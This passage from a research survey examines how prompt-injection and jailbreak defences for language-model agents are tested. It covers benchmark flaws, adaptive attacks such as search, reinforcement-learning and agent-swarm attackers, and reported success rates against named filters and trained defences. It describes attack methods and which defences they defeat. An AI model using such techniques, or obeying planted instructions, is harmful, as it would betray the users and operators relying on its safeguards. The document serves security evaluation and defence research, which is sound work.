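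The StruQ paper reports that GCG attacks succeeded more often than not and says that StruQ is not fully secure. A later survey, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), credits StruQ with "<2% attack success" but does not mention that the figure covers only handwritten attacks. A reader who relied on that line would wrongly expect GCG to fail almost every time.

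### Agents, and what a benchmark permits

Agents let researchers test what a system does as well as what it prints. InjecAgent, released in 2024, has 1,054 cases in which the attacker tries either to harm the user directly or to steal private data. The tools' responses are scripted in advance, and the planted instruction comes in a basic and an "enhanced" wording. AgentDojo, from the same year, simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. It began with 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues count 949 injection cases in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which suggests that they used an enlarged version.

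The four tests make different assumptions about the attacker:

| Test | Attacker's knowledge | Where the text goes | Does the attack respond to the defence? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | That the application uses an LLM, but not its instructions or model | End of the data | No | The model performs the attacker's task |
| StruQ | The prompt and its formatting, plus the model's gradients for GCG | End of the data | In some attacks | The model prints a fixed phrase |
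| InjecAgent | No knowledge of the defence | A tool's scripted response | No | The agent follows the planted instruction |
| AgentDojo | Depends on the attack; one built-in attack uses knowledge of the tools | Content that the agent's tools return | Not in the built-in attacks, but researchers can add others | The agent carries out the attacker's task |

The AgentDojo row covers both what the benchmark permits and what it supplies. Its developers designed it so that others could add attacks and defences. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) marks it as the only extensible suite among eight earlier ones, but classes the attacks in all eight as static. A paper that runs AgentDojo with only a built-in attack has therefore tested a static attacker, even though the benchmark allows other attacks to be added. Nasr and colleagues' results on the same benchmark show how much difference this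 can make.

Agent tests also reuse earlier attack texts. Agent Security Bench, a 400-case test suite, includes a combined attack that uses the same techniques as Liu and colleagues' Combined Attack. Liu and colleagues had tested theirs on spam filters and summarisers, where the attacker only wants a different answer. In Agent Security Bench, the attack has to make an agent choose a particular tool.

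### A simple filter with nearly perfect scores

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested how strong a defence must still be to do well on these suites. They placed two filters between an agent and its tools, each a language model with a short set of instructions. The first, the Minimizer, removes private information the tool doesn't need from the agent's request before it is sent. The second, the Sanitizer, compares the tool's output with the user's task and rewrites it without suspicious instructions. Neither filter needs retraining, and the researchers used the same Sanitizer instructions for every benchmark.

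Most of the protection came from the Sanitizer. With GPT-4o as the agent, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.7% to 0%. The rate fell from 56.1% to 0% on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents to which the researchers added data-stealing attacks, and from 8.3% to 0.3% on the basic InjecAgent cases. On Agent Security Bench, it fell only from 68.8% to 16.3%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes "perfect security" on all four. Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame the remaining successes on Agent Security Bench itself, because it counts any use of its attack tools as a successful attack, even though some of those tools do harmless things.

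On AgentDojo without attacks, the Sanitizer filter reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed from 83.0% to 74.1%. Under attack, it raised that share from 50.0% to 69.2%. Adding the Minimizer reduced task completion without attacks to 58.4% and couldn't lower the attack success rate, which was already zero. CaMeL, a much more elaborate defence that runs the agent's actions through a restricted program interpreter, also stopped essentially every attack, but completed only 53.6% of tasks without attacks.

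Scores like these could reflect an excellent Sanitizer or easy tests. To find out, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it in three stages on the Slack part of AgentDojo, moving to the next stage only where the previous one had failed. A built-in attack never succeeded. Seven new templates, which disguise the planted instruction as trustworthy background information, succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model that was given information about the defence and revised its attack over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30.0%. Against PromptArmor, a competing filter with a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded in 75.5% of cases, mostly through the fixed templates, which had not been adapted to it.

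The tests were therefore easy, at least in this part of AgentDojo. The researchers describe the attacks on the Sanitizer as having limited success, and it did resist attack much better than PromptArmor. But it still failed in three cases out of ten, which is far from perfect security, and the built-in attack did not reveal the difference.

### Faults that came with the benchmarks

Another problem, besides weak attacks, is how Agent Security Bench handles tool selection. It has an agent choose tools for each part of a task, then adds the attacker's tools even if the agent left them out, and counts the use of such a tool as a successful attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, citing Greshake and colleagues, object that an indirect injection is supposed to influence the agent through untrusted text, not change its choices from outside. When they let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including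 the attacker's, the success rate against undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, so most of the apparent vulnerability had come from the benchmark.

The same suite measures usefulness badly. Its tools return fixed responses whatever input the agent gives them, and the score depends on whether the agent called the expected tools. One model got full marks by calling every available tool at each step. The order of the calls doesn't count, even though an agent that pays a bill before checking the balance may have done the job wrong.

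AgentDojo's faults were mainly in how it measured usefulness. Some injections replaced information the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent could not finish the task even if it ignored the attacker. Some scoring rules were also too rigid. One task requires the agent to send somebody a summary of an article, and the agent fails if the recipient's inbox gains more than one message, even when one of them is the correct summary. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such cases, undefended GPT-4o completed 72.2% of user tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

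InjecAgent does not measure whether an agent is useful, so an agent that refuses to do anything would look perfectly safe. It also leaves little room for a new defence to show improvement, because the basic attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4o in only 8.3% of cases and the enhanced ones in 3.8%. The enhanced attacks probably did worse because their wording looks more obviously malicious.

These faults skew results in different directions. Forced tools make agents and defences look less secure than they are, and overwritten data makes agents under attack look less useful. Weak attacks make agents and defences look more secure than they are. Researchers who inherit a benchmark therefore can't correct for its faults by assuming that every defence is worse than reported.

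Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise researchers to stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench results in security evaluations. They credit AgentDojo with helping to start the field, but recommend their own corrected version, AgentDojo-Revised. They argue that future benchmarks should include adaptive attacks and report attack success together with usefulness both under attack and without one. They also propose the Sanitizer as a standard baseline for later papers.

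AgentDojo's critics, rather than its original developers, released the corrections as a separate version. Researchers who use it can't compare their results directly with older ones, but the original version still has the faults. A table that mixed results from both versions could list undefended GPT-4o at 60.9% and a new defence at 72.2%, even though the whole improvement might come from the corrected scoring.

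## The view that borrowed attackers make defences look strong

Some researchers think that defences look strong mainly because people test them on attacks taken from earlier papers. Nasr and colleagues make this case most fully in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They describe two common tests for new defences. One replays a fixed set of jailbreaks or injections that worked on older models. The other runs a general attack such as GCG with modest computing power and without adapting it to the defence. A low attack success rate on either test shows that the defence stops those attacks, but readers wrongly conclude that it would also stop an attacker who knows about the defence.

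Nasr and colleagues think the habit grew out of research on image classifiers, where short programs find attacks far more reliably than people do. Researchers tried to repeat this with language models, but automated attacks on text are slow and expensive, need a lot of tuning, and often do worse than skilled people. Nasr and colleagues call the testing of LLM defences "strictly worse" than that of image classifiers a decade earlier. Two of them, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, also co-wrote the GCG paper, so they are partly objecting to how others use their attack.

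### Twelve defences, attacked again

To support the argument, Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences that work in different ways and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to succeed. They adapted four existing kinds of attack, all of which repeat a cycle of proposing texts, scoring the results, keeping the best and revising them.

They used the gradient attack, GCG, on only one defence because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. For the reinforcement-learning attack, they trained a language model as the attacker and gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. In each session, this model had five tries at a case and saw the defended system's output and a score after each try. It went through 32 sessions per case, and training favoured whatever scored well. The scores depended largely on how likely the target model was to produce the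 text the attacker wanted, and an ordinary chatbot user can't see that likelihood.

In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. This attack needs only the system's replies and actions, although it also received the confidence score when attacking a filter. It could make up to 800 queries per case. The fourth method was a public contest for human attackers.

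Two of the 12 defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues tested them on HarmBench requests. RPO adds an automatically optimised instruction to the prompt. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and GCG 96%. Circuit Breakers trains the model on adversarial examples, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it every time. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection:

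| Defence | How it works | Success rate in a static or original test | Success rate of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | At most 2% for handwritten attacks, 58% for GCG on Llama | 100% |
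| MetaSecAlign | Similar training, tested on agents | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Missed almost no attacks | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice, once without the user's request, and compares its actions | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

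The filters' figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and MELON's are for Llama 3.3 70B, both on 80 AgentDojo cases.

The low static figures depend heavily on the model behind the defence. With no defence, AgentDojo's static attack succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Spotlighting or Model Armor it succeeded 28% of the time, and with PromptGuard 26%. Comparing these figures with the undefended rate shows, even without an adaptive attack, that the three defences did very little. The 1% figure for Spotlighting came from combining it with the MetaSecAlign model, which already resisted the static attack 95% of the time.

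The results for GPT-5 Mini support the view better. The static attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, so a researcher using that test would have given any defence a perfect score. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor. These defences seem to have helped somewhat on this model, although Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences add no robustness. They expect that a larger budget would produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

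### The human attackers

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. Together they beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

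Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. In the Spotlighting challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the defence seemed to make things worse, since the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. These rates are a poor measure of the defences because participants differed in skill and chose how hard to try. But they show that participants can have a perfect record as a group even when each attempt has a very low chance of success.

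The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, and the participants together succeeded on all of them, but this compares up to several hundred people with one run of a program. A dedicated individual did about as well as the program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues still recommend that researchers try to break their own defences by hand, because whoever designed a defence is often best placed to find its weaknesses.

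### Two more tests in 2026

Geng and colleagues tested eight prompt-injection defences on their PIArena platform, usually with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, behind them. They wrote an adaptive attack that needs no access to the weights. Another copy of Qwen3-4B rewrites the planted instruction using ten strategies. If every version fails, it makes the text less conspicuous if the defence blocked it and more forceful if the model did not follow it.

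They compared this attack with two static ones, the bare instruction and the Combined Attack from OpenPromptInjection. The table gives averages over 13 datasets. The last column shows how well the system did its ordinary job when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Bare instruction | Combined Attack | Adaptive attack | Usefulness without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 72% | 99% | 74% |
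| PISanitizer | 11% | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 4% | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| DataFilter | 37% | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PromptArmor | 50% | 58% | 92% | 74% |
| DataSentinel | 26% | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| PromptGuard | 30% | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 27% | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| AttentionTracker | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |

The adaptive attack did far better than either static attack against every defence except AttentionTracker, which blocks so much ordinary text that the system is almost useless. Geng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether attacks succeeded, and they agreed with 98 of the 100 decisions they checked by hand.

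These results also show that adaptation is only part of the problem. Geng and colleagues measured a 0% attack success rate against both PromptGuard and PIGuard on OpenPromptInjection and InjecAgent. On the new datasets, even static attacks succeeded against them 22% to 30% of the time. The new datasets also used more realistic planted goals, such as adding a phishing link or an advertisement to an answer. On one set of questions, the bare instruction, without any adaptation, succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 and 83% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. So a static test can be demanding if its tasks are new, and older benchmarks may be easy partly because of the goals they give the attacker.

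He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences on AgentDojo before proposing their own, RETA. For each defence they recorded the success rates of the best static attack and the best adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that had done very well against static attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. On Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks than for static ones.

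The two averages are not directly comparable, because He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, to save computing time. They picked those 40 from cases where a simple attack had already worked on the undefended model, so easier cases could explain some of the increase.

Comparing the defences with the undefended model on the same 40 cases avoids this problem. The average success rate of six adaptive attacks was 32.1% with no defence and 33.8% with PIGuard. PIGuard therefore gave no measurable protection against the adaptive attacks, although it had reduced the average rate on the 420 static cases from 33.3% to 3.3%. MetaSecAlign did better, with an adaptive rate of 12.5%.

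### Defence papers and laboratory reports in 2026

Nasr and colleagues later published their paper at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. Several defence papers from 2026 include the kind of test they asked for. In one, He and colleagues attacked the defence RETA in six adaptive ways and report an average success rate of 2.9% on Qwen3-4B. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model as the attacker, much as PAIR does. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses deceptive pop-ups refined separately for each defence, and describes adaptive testing of web agents as still limited in scope.

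These papers use "adaptive" for attacks that involve very different amounts of effort. The web-agent attacker gets up to ten rounds of queries, while the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* could make 800 queries. Researchers may also update the attacker but keep an old test of success. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a new attacking model for each target, but still counted an attack as successful if the response began with the word "hacked", much like the test in the StruQ paper.

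Some newer defences enforce rules outside the model, for example by checking every action before an agent takes it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that researchers are again judging such defences mostly by static benchmarks. They write in the abstract that all of these defences have had only static tests. This is too strong, since they acknowledge later in the paper that Progent's designers had already tried adaptive attacks on part of that defence.

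AI developers also run adaptive tests. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The rates for ten and a hundred attempts are lower than the 38% and 99%, approximately, that would result if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, but they are much more alarming than the single-attempt rate. OpenAI has gone further by using an attacking model, GPT-Red, to make its other models more robust.

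Google's tests show how much results can change when the attacker improves. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. They cite Google's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which found that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and can make 320 attempts in total. When Gemini 4 Argon ran these agents against itself, the attack succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within all 320.

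The attack almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts when the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the agents. Someone who used only that attacker would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was close to secure, even though the attack was adaptive. Several open-weight models did much worse, with the strongest attacker succeeding in 99% of scenarios against Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

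Kurakin and colleagues measured the 34% with Google's protections around the model switched off, and the attacker's goal was a random, usually harmless action, such as logging someone's vital signs. They chose such goals because a model may refuse a harmful action even when it hasn't noticed that an attacker requested it. The 34% is therefore not the chance of a harmful attack on a Google product.

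### How designers of the broken defences responded

A later version of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) still reports low success rates for static attacks on AgentDojo, between 0.7% and 2.2% on three further models. It adds tests with GCG, which go beyond fixed prompts, but the 96% in *The Attacker Moves Second* came from the search attack, not GCG.

Some other designers whose defences failed have evidently accepted that static tests are not enough, and have helped build stronger attacks. Chawin Sitawarin, who worked on StruQ, also ran the search attack for Nasr and colleagues. Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, who worked on MetaSecAlign, helped create RL-Hammer, a trained attacker that succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Jinyuan Jia worked on DataSentinel and then on PIArena, where the adaptive attack succeeded against DataSentinel 45% of the time.

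### Did borrowing cause the weak tests?

These experiments show that weak tests mislead people, but not that citation made the tests weak. To show that, someone would have to compare defence papers that inherited their attacks with similar papers that did not. Nasr and colleagues chose their 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, not to make this comparison. They also give a partly different explanation, which is that researchers fall back on old prompts and low-compute automated runs because effective automated attacks are lacking and the existing ones take a lot of compute.

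Two of the 12 defences fit poorly with the idea that borrowing was the main problem. Chen and colleagues designed new attacks against StruQ and reported that GCG often broke it. Data Sentinel's designers tested it against adaptive attacks as well as GCG and found that it missed almost none. They had done what the critics ask for, but their attacks were too weak.

Borrowing can also make a test stronger. Nasr and colleagues reused tasks from AgentDojo and HarmBench, followed the published version of GCG, and based their search attack on an open-source program. Later, He and colleagues borrowed that search attack with its default settings, along with the attack from PIArena. Unlike a copied list of old prompts, these attacks still adapt to each new defence. But adaptive attacks are often hard to copy. Kurakin and colleagues report that most teams withhold their code or attacking models for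 fear of misuse, and that the one reproducible open-source attacker they found succeeded in only 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that familiar attacks make a defence look good because its designers built it around them. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all classifiers trained on known jailbreaks or injections. Testing such a classifier on similar examples shows little about how it handles new ones. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on static attacks plus adaptive ones generated by RL-Hammer. The model got better at resisting attacks like those in its training, but the success rate of an unfamiliar static attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

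The PIArena results for PISanitizer may be another example. The Combined Attack, which PISanitizer's designers had used in their own tests, succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 11% for the bare instruction, although the Combined Attack is the stronger of the two on undefended models. Borrowing an attack can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is, even when a different static attack would have exposed the weakness, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues' new templates did with PromptArmor.

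### Objections to the adaptive results

The number of queries these attacks need is a weak reason to dismiss the results as unrealistic. In the successful AgentDojo attacks, the search typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. An attacker doesn't need a research team either. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used AI coding assistants to read the code of three defences, including DataSentinel and MELON, and write attacks against them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

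The assumption that attackers get feedback is harder to justify. Someone who hides text in an email may never learn how the recipient's agent responded, let alone see a filter's confidence score. The attacker could practise on a similar system, but that system would probably have to run the same model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, attacks optimised on small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5. The high success rates therefore apply best to attackers who can repeatedly test their attacks on the target system or a close copy of it.

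Another objection is that the results don't allow defences to be ranked. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, since they used different tasks and attacks for different defences. Reported results for MetaSecAlign, for example, vary widely. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time in the test by Nasr and colleagues, 12.5% on Qwen3-4B in the test by He and colleagues, and 21% in PIArena, which lists the defence under its other name, SecAlign++. The models, tasks and attackers all differed, so none of these figures is definitive.

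Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters have some value, since they are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attackers. PIGuard's results against static attacks support this. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding either PIGuard or Protect AI reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Many companies would not accept such a loss for protection against unsophisticated attackers.

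Finally, the 12 defences did not include CaMeL or other systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, which are the kind most likely to survive. Nasr and colleagues left them out because the attack could not have worked in most of their scenarios. They also note that such systems suit only some tasks and are noticeably less useful. The paper by He and colleagues excludes them too. The adaptive results are therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist malicious text, but weak evidence about defences that restrict what the system can do.

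Two smaller tests suggest that this difference matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an adaptive attacker against nine defence set-ups for hundreds of rounds to see whether it could extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

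Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of permissions. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, written specifically for Progent, succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one weak model and one handwritten attack template, and an adaptive attack that succeeds less often than static ones is probably weak. They don't claim to have shown that Progent is secure, and they leave stronger, optimised attacks for later work.

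## The view that the field shares too few conventions

MetaSecAlign's results range from 12.5% to 96%, and nobody can tell how much of that spread comes from the defence and how much from the tests. Some researchers think this is the field's main problem. They think defining a new attacker in each paper does more harm to the field than reusing an old one.

If two teams assume different attackers, a reader can't tell whether one defence did better because it is stronger or because its test was easier. On this view, inheriting a threat model is worthwhile because it makes results comparable, even when nobody has made a new argument for that model.

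### Simpler goals that a program can check

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares LLM research with a decade of work on image classifiers. In that work, the attacker had a clear goal, to make the classifier choose a wrong label, and usually a fixed limit on how much the image could be changed. Researchers also had reliable attacks, such as AutoAttack, and shared leaderboards, such as RobustBench. Even so, later tests broke more than 50 published defences. Schwinn and colleagues fear that LLM researchers will repeat this history, this time without clear goals or shared tests.

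Researchers have not agreed on what limits to place on an attacker's messages to an LLM, or on what counts as harm. HarmBench, for example, treats reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models lose points for a design choice as well as for weak safeguards.

LLM researchers also lack a useful check on their own attacks. In image research, an attacker who may change the whole image should always succeed, so if the attack fails, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on LLMs often fail even with no limit on the text, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the defence works.

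Schwinn and colleagues propose dividing the problem into smaller ones. Researchers could test whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect without an LLM judge. Or they could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. They would then know that a successful input exists, so any failure to get the key would be due to the attack. Schwinn and colleagues also ask academics to favour open models, which don't change without notice, and reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code.

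The obvious drawback is a loss of realism. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledged that deployed systems include filters and monitoring, and that people had beaten leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed. They still considered adaptive attacks crucial, but doubted that outsiders would break many LLM defences, because the work takes too many resources. Later that year Nasr and colleagues broke 12, using attacks that needed a lot of computing power.

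### Small choices that move the result

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines sources of error at each stage of a safety test, from the dataset to the attack to the judge. Jailbreak datasets usually contain 100 to 500 requests, and many researchers use only some of those requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two methods whose measured success rates differ by several percentage points may therefore be equally effective.

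A team saves money by using fewer requests. But if its paper doesn't say which ones it chose, the next team has to rerun every older method on its own selection, which can cost the field more than the first team saved.

Details of the code also affect an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in six ways that a careful researcher might choose. It succeeded 77% of the time with the prompt format recommended by Meta, the model's developer, and 85% with the default format in a popular software library. Storing the model's weights less precisely gave 71%, and leaving out the system message gave 47%. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but probably not the fall to 47%. In another test, on Llama 2, mishandling an invisible space in the target text reduced GCG's success rate by 28%.

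Beyer and colleagues also compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on about 5.3 million responses. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. If a new attack or defence changes the style of a model's answers, the style itself may affect the judge's scores. They therefore recommend using several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand.

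Judge errors favour attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed responses as successes, independently each time. An attack that never works would still appear to succeed on 5% of requests with one attempt, and on about 64% (1 − 0.95^20) with 20 attempts. Giving every attack the same maximum number of attempts reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some attacks finish early and others use every attempt.

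Beyer and colleagues also give reasons not to demand perfect tests. Small datasets let university groups try ideas quickly, and a large effect shows up even with 50 requests. Image generation advanced rapidly despite metrics that people had criticised as biased. Noise does the most harm when researchers rank methods that differ only slightly, and less when an attack raises the success rate against a defence from near 0% to near 100%.

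### Eleven attacks on equal budgets

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026), a different group from RETA's designers, reran 11 black-box jailbreaks, giving each the same limit on calls to the target model. They limited calls rather than computation because every black-box attack needs calls and anyone can count them, while outsiders can only estimate how much computation a closed model performs. Companies also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send repeated attacks.

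Each response from the target, including a refusal, counted as one call. An attack stopped at its first success or after 100 calls, though attacks made of a few fixed templates stopped when the templates ran out. Every attack that used a language model to write prompts used the same small model, and Llama Guard 4 scored all the answers. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and GPT-4o.

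The table gives average success rates over the five targets on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. Best-of-N makes random changes to a request and tries again. In the other four attacks, a language model writes or rewrites the prompts.

| Calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
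| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM ranked first at every call budget, but the order below it changed. Among the eight attacks in the full ranking, PAIR ranked last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. A paper that allowed five calls would have put PAIR slightly ahead of Best-of-N, but one that allowed 100 would have put it 24 percentage points behind.

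The order of the attacks also changed on a single model as the number of calls grew. Against the smaller Llama 3.1, using 200 HarmBench requests, TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5%, a difference of nine requests. He and colleagues checked their curves by repeatedly resampling the requests, and found that the general pattern held but that some methods were too close to separate. They did not rerun the attacks, so the check does not account for randomness in the attacks themselves.

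Counting only calls to the target leaves out other resources an attack uses. On the JailbreakBench requests, ReNeLLM passed a 60% success rate against the smaller Llama 3.1 with one call to the target per request, but it also needed 17.5 calls to its attacking model on average. PAIR needed 13 calls to the target and only 7.1 to its attacking model. Someone afraid of losing an account would choose ReNeLLM, while someone short of computing power might choose PAIR.

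Giving attacks an equal budget doesn't produce a single correct ranking either. In a further test with 20 calls and a different judge, TAP beat ReNeLLM on GPT-5 by 50% to 31%, but lost on Gemini 3.1 Pro by 12% to 54%. Results also depend on the attacking model. When He and colleagues replaced it with another of similar size, AutoDAN's average success rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%.

### Who controls the system prompt, and which setting counts

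Some published jailbreaks require the attacker to change the target's system prompt, while others let the attacker write only the user's message. Both assumptions are realistic, since a developer building on a model can set the system prompt and an ordinary chatbot user cannot. But when the two kinds of jailbreak are compared, one attacker has more power. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) therefore restricted all 19 attacks in its tests to a single user message. It did not measure how much controlling the system prompt helps an attacker, although GCG's lower success rate without a system message suggests that the system prompt can matter a great deal.

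They also point out that papers calculate the attack success rate differently. Some count the requests on which at least one attempt works, some average over all attempts, and others count a request as broken if any variant of the attack works. Suppose an attack makes five attempts at each of 100 requests and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them. The average over attempts is 50/500, or 10%, while the share of requests broken is 50%. Luo and Han count a request as broken if any attempt with any variant works, and they fix a maximum number of calls.

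Repeating requests without a jailbreak greatly increased the success rate, as Nguyen and colleagues had also found. The judge counted 58% of the harmful requests to Vicuna as successes after five attempts and 98% after 80. Luo and Han set limits of 5 to 80 attempts and kept them equal only within each type of attack, so their results don't allow a fair comparison between types.

Even a paper that reports its budget may give the result for only one setting of the attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR against the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with three prompt templates and one, two or three rounds of revision. The best of the nine settings succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, and the average was 39.7%. For 88% of the requests, at least one template succeeded with three rounds.

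The gap was larger for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a made-up code. Its best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, the average of 36 settings was 15.9%, and every request fell to at least one setting. To express such gaps, Maple and colleagues propose a measure called variant sensitivity:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − average rate) / best rate.

It is 0 when all settings work equally well and approaches 1 when only one works. For bijection learning it was 0.80.

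The average depends on which settings researchers include. Fifteen of the 36 bijection settings never succeeded, and without them the average would rise to 27.3%. The attacker also gets more attempts in the combined figures. Maple and colleagues did not run PAIR's best template three times as a comparison, so the rise from 69% to 88% could come from using different templates, from repeated attempts or from both. Under their proposed standard, authors would avoid some of this ambiguity by listing every setting they tried and its success rate, along with the best, average and combined rates.

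### Most published numbers hold up in their own settings

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreak Foundry* that published success rates are reliable. They used AI agents to turn 30 jailbreak papers into working code, 22 with the help of the original code and eight from the text alone. They then repeated one main result from each paper, matching its target model, dataset, attack settings and judge as closely as they could.

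On average, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and the typical difference was 5.7 points. The procedure also favoured agreement with the published rates, but only for low results. If a result came out more than ten points too low, another agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them, but results that came out too high didn't get this check.

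Even with that bias, these results suggest that most of the published numbers are roughly right for the settings in which the original researchers obtained them. Comparing numbers from different settings can mislead, however. Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one dataset and one judge, but they kept each attack's default settings, so the attackers still had unequal budgets.

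*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test built for MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. When the researchers tried published attacks under new conditions, they could not reproduce some of the original success rates. They attribute this to newer models, attacks that transfer poorly, and the lack of a standard definition of success.

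### Threat profiles and a common benchmark

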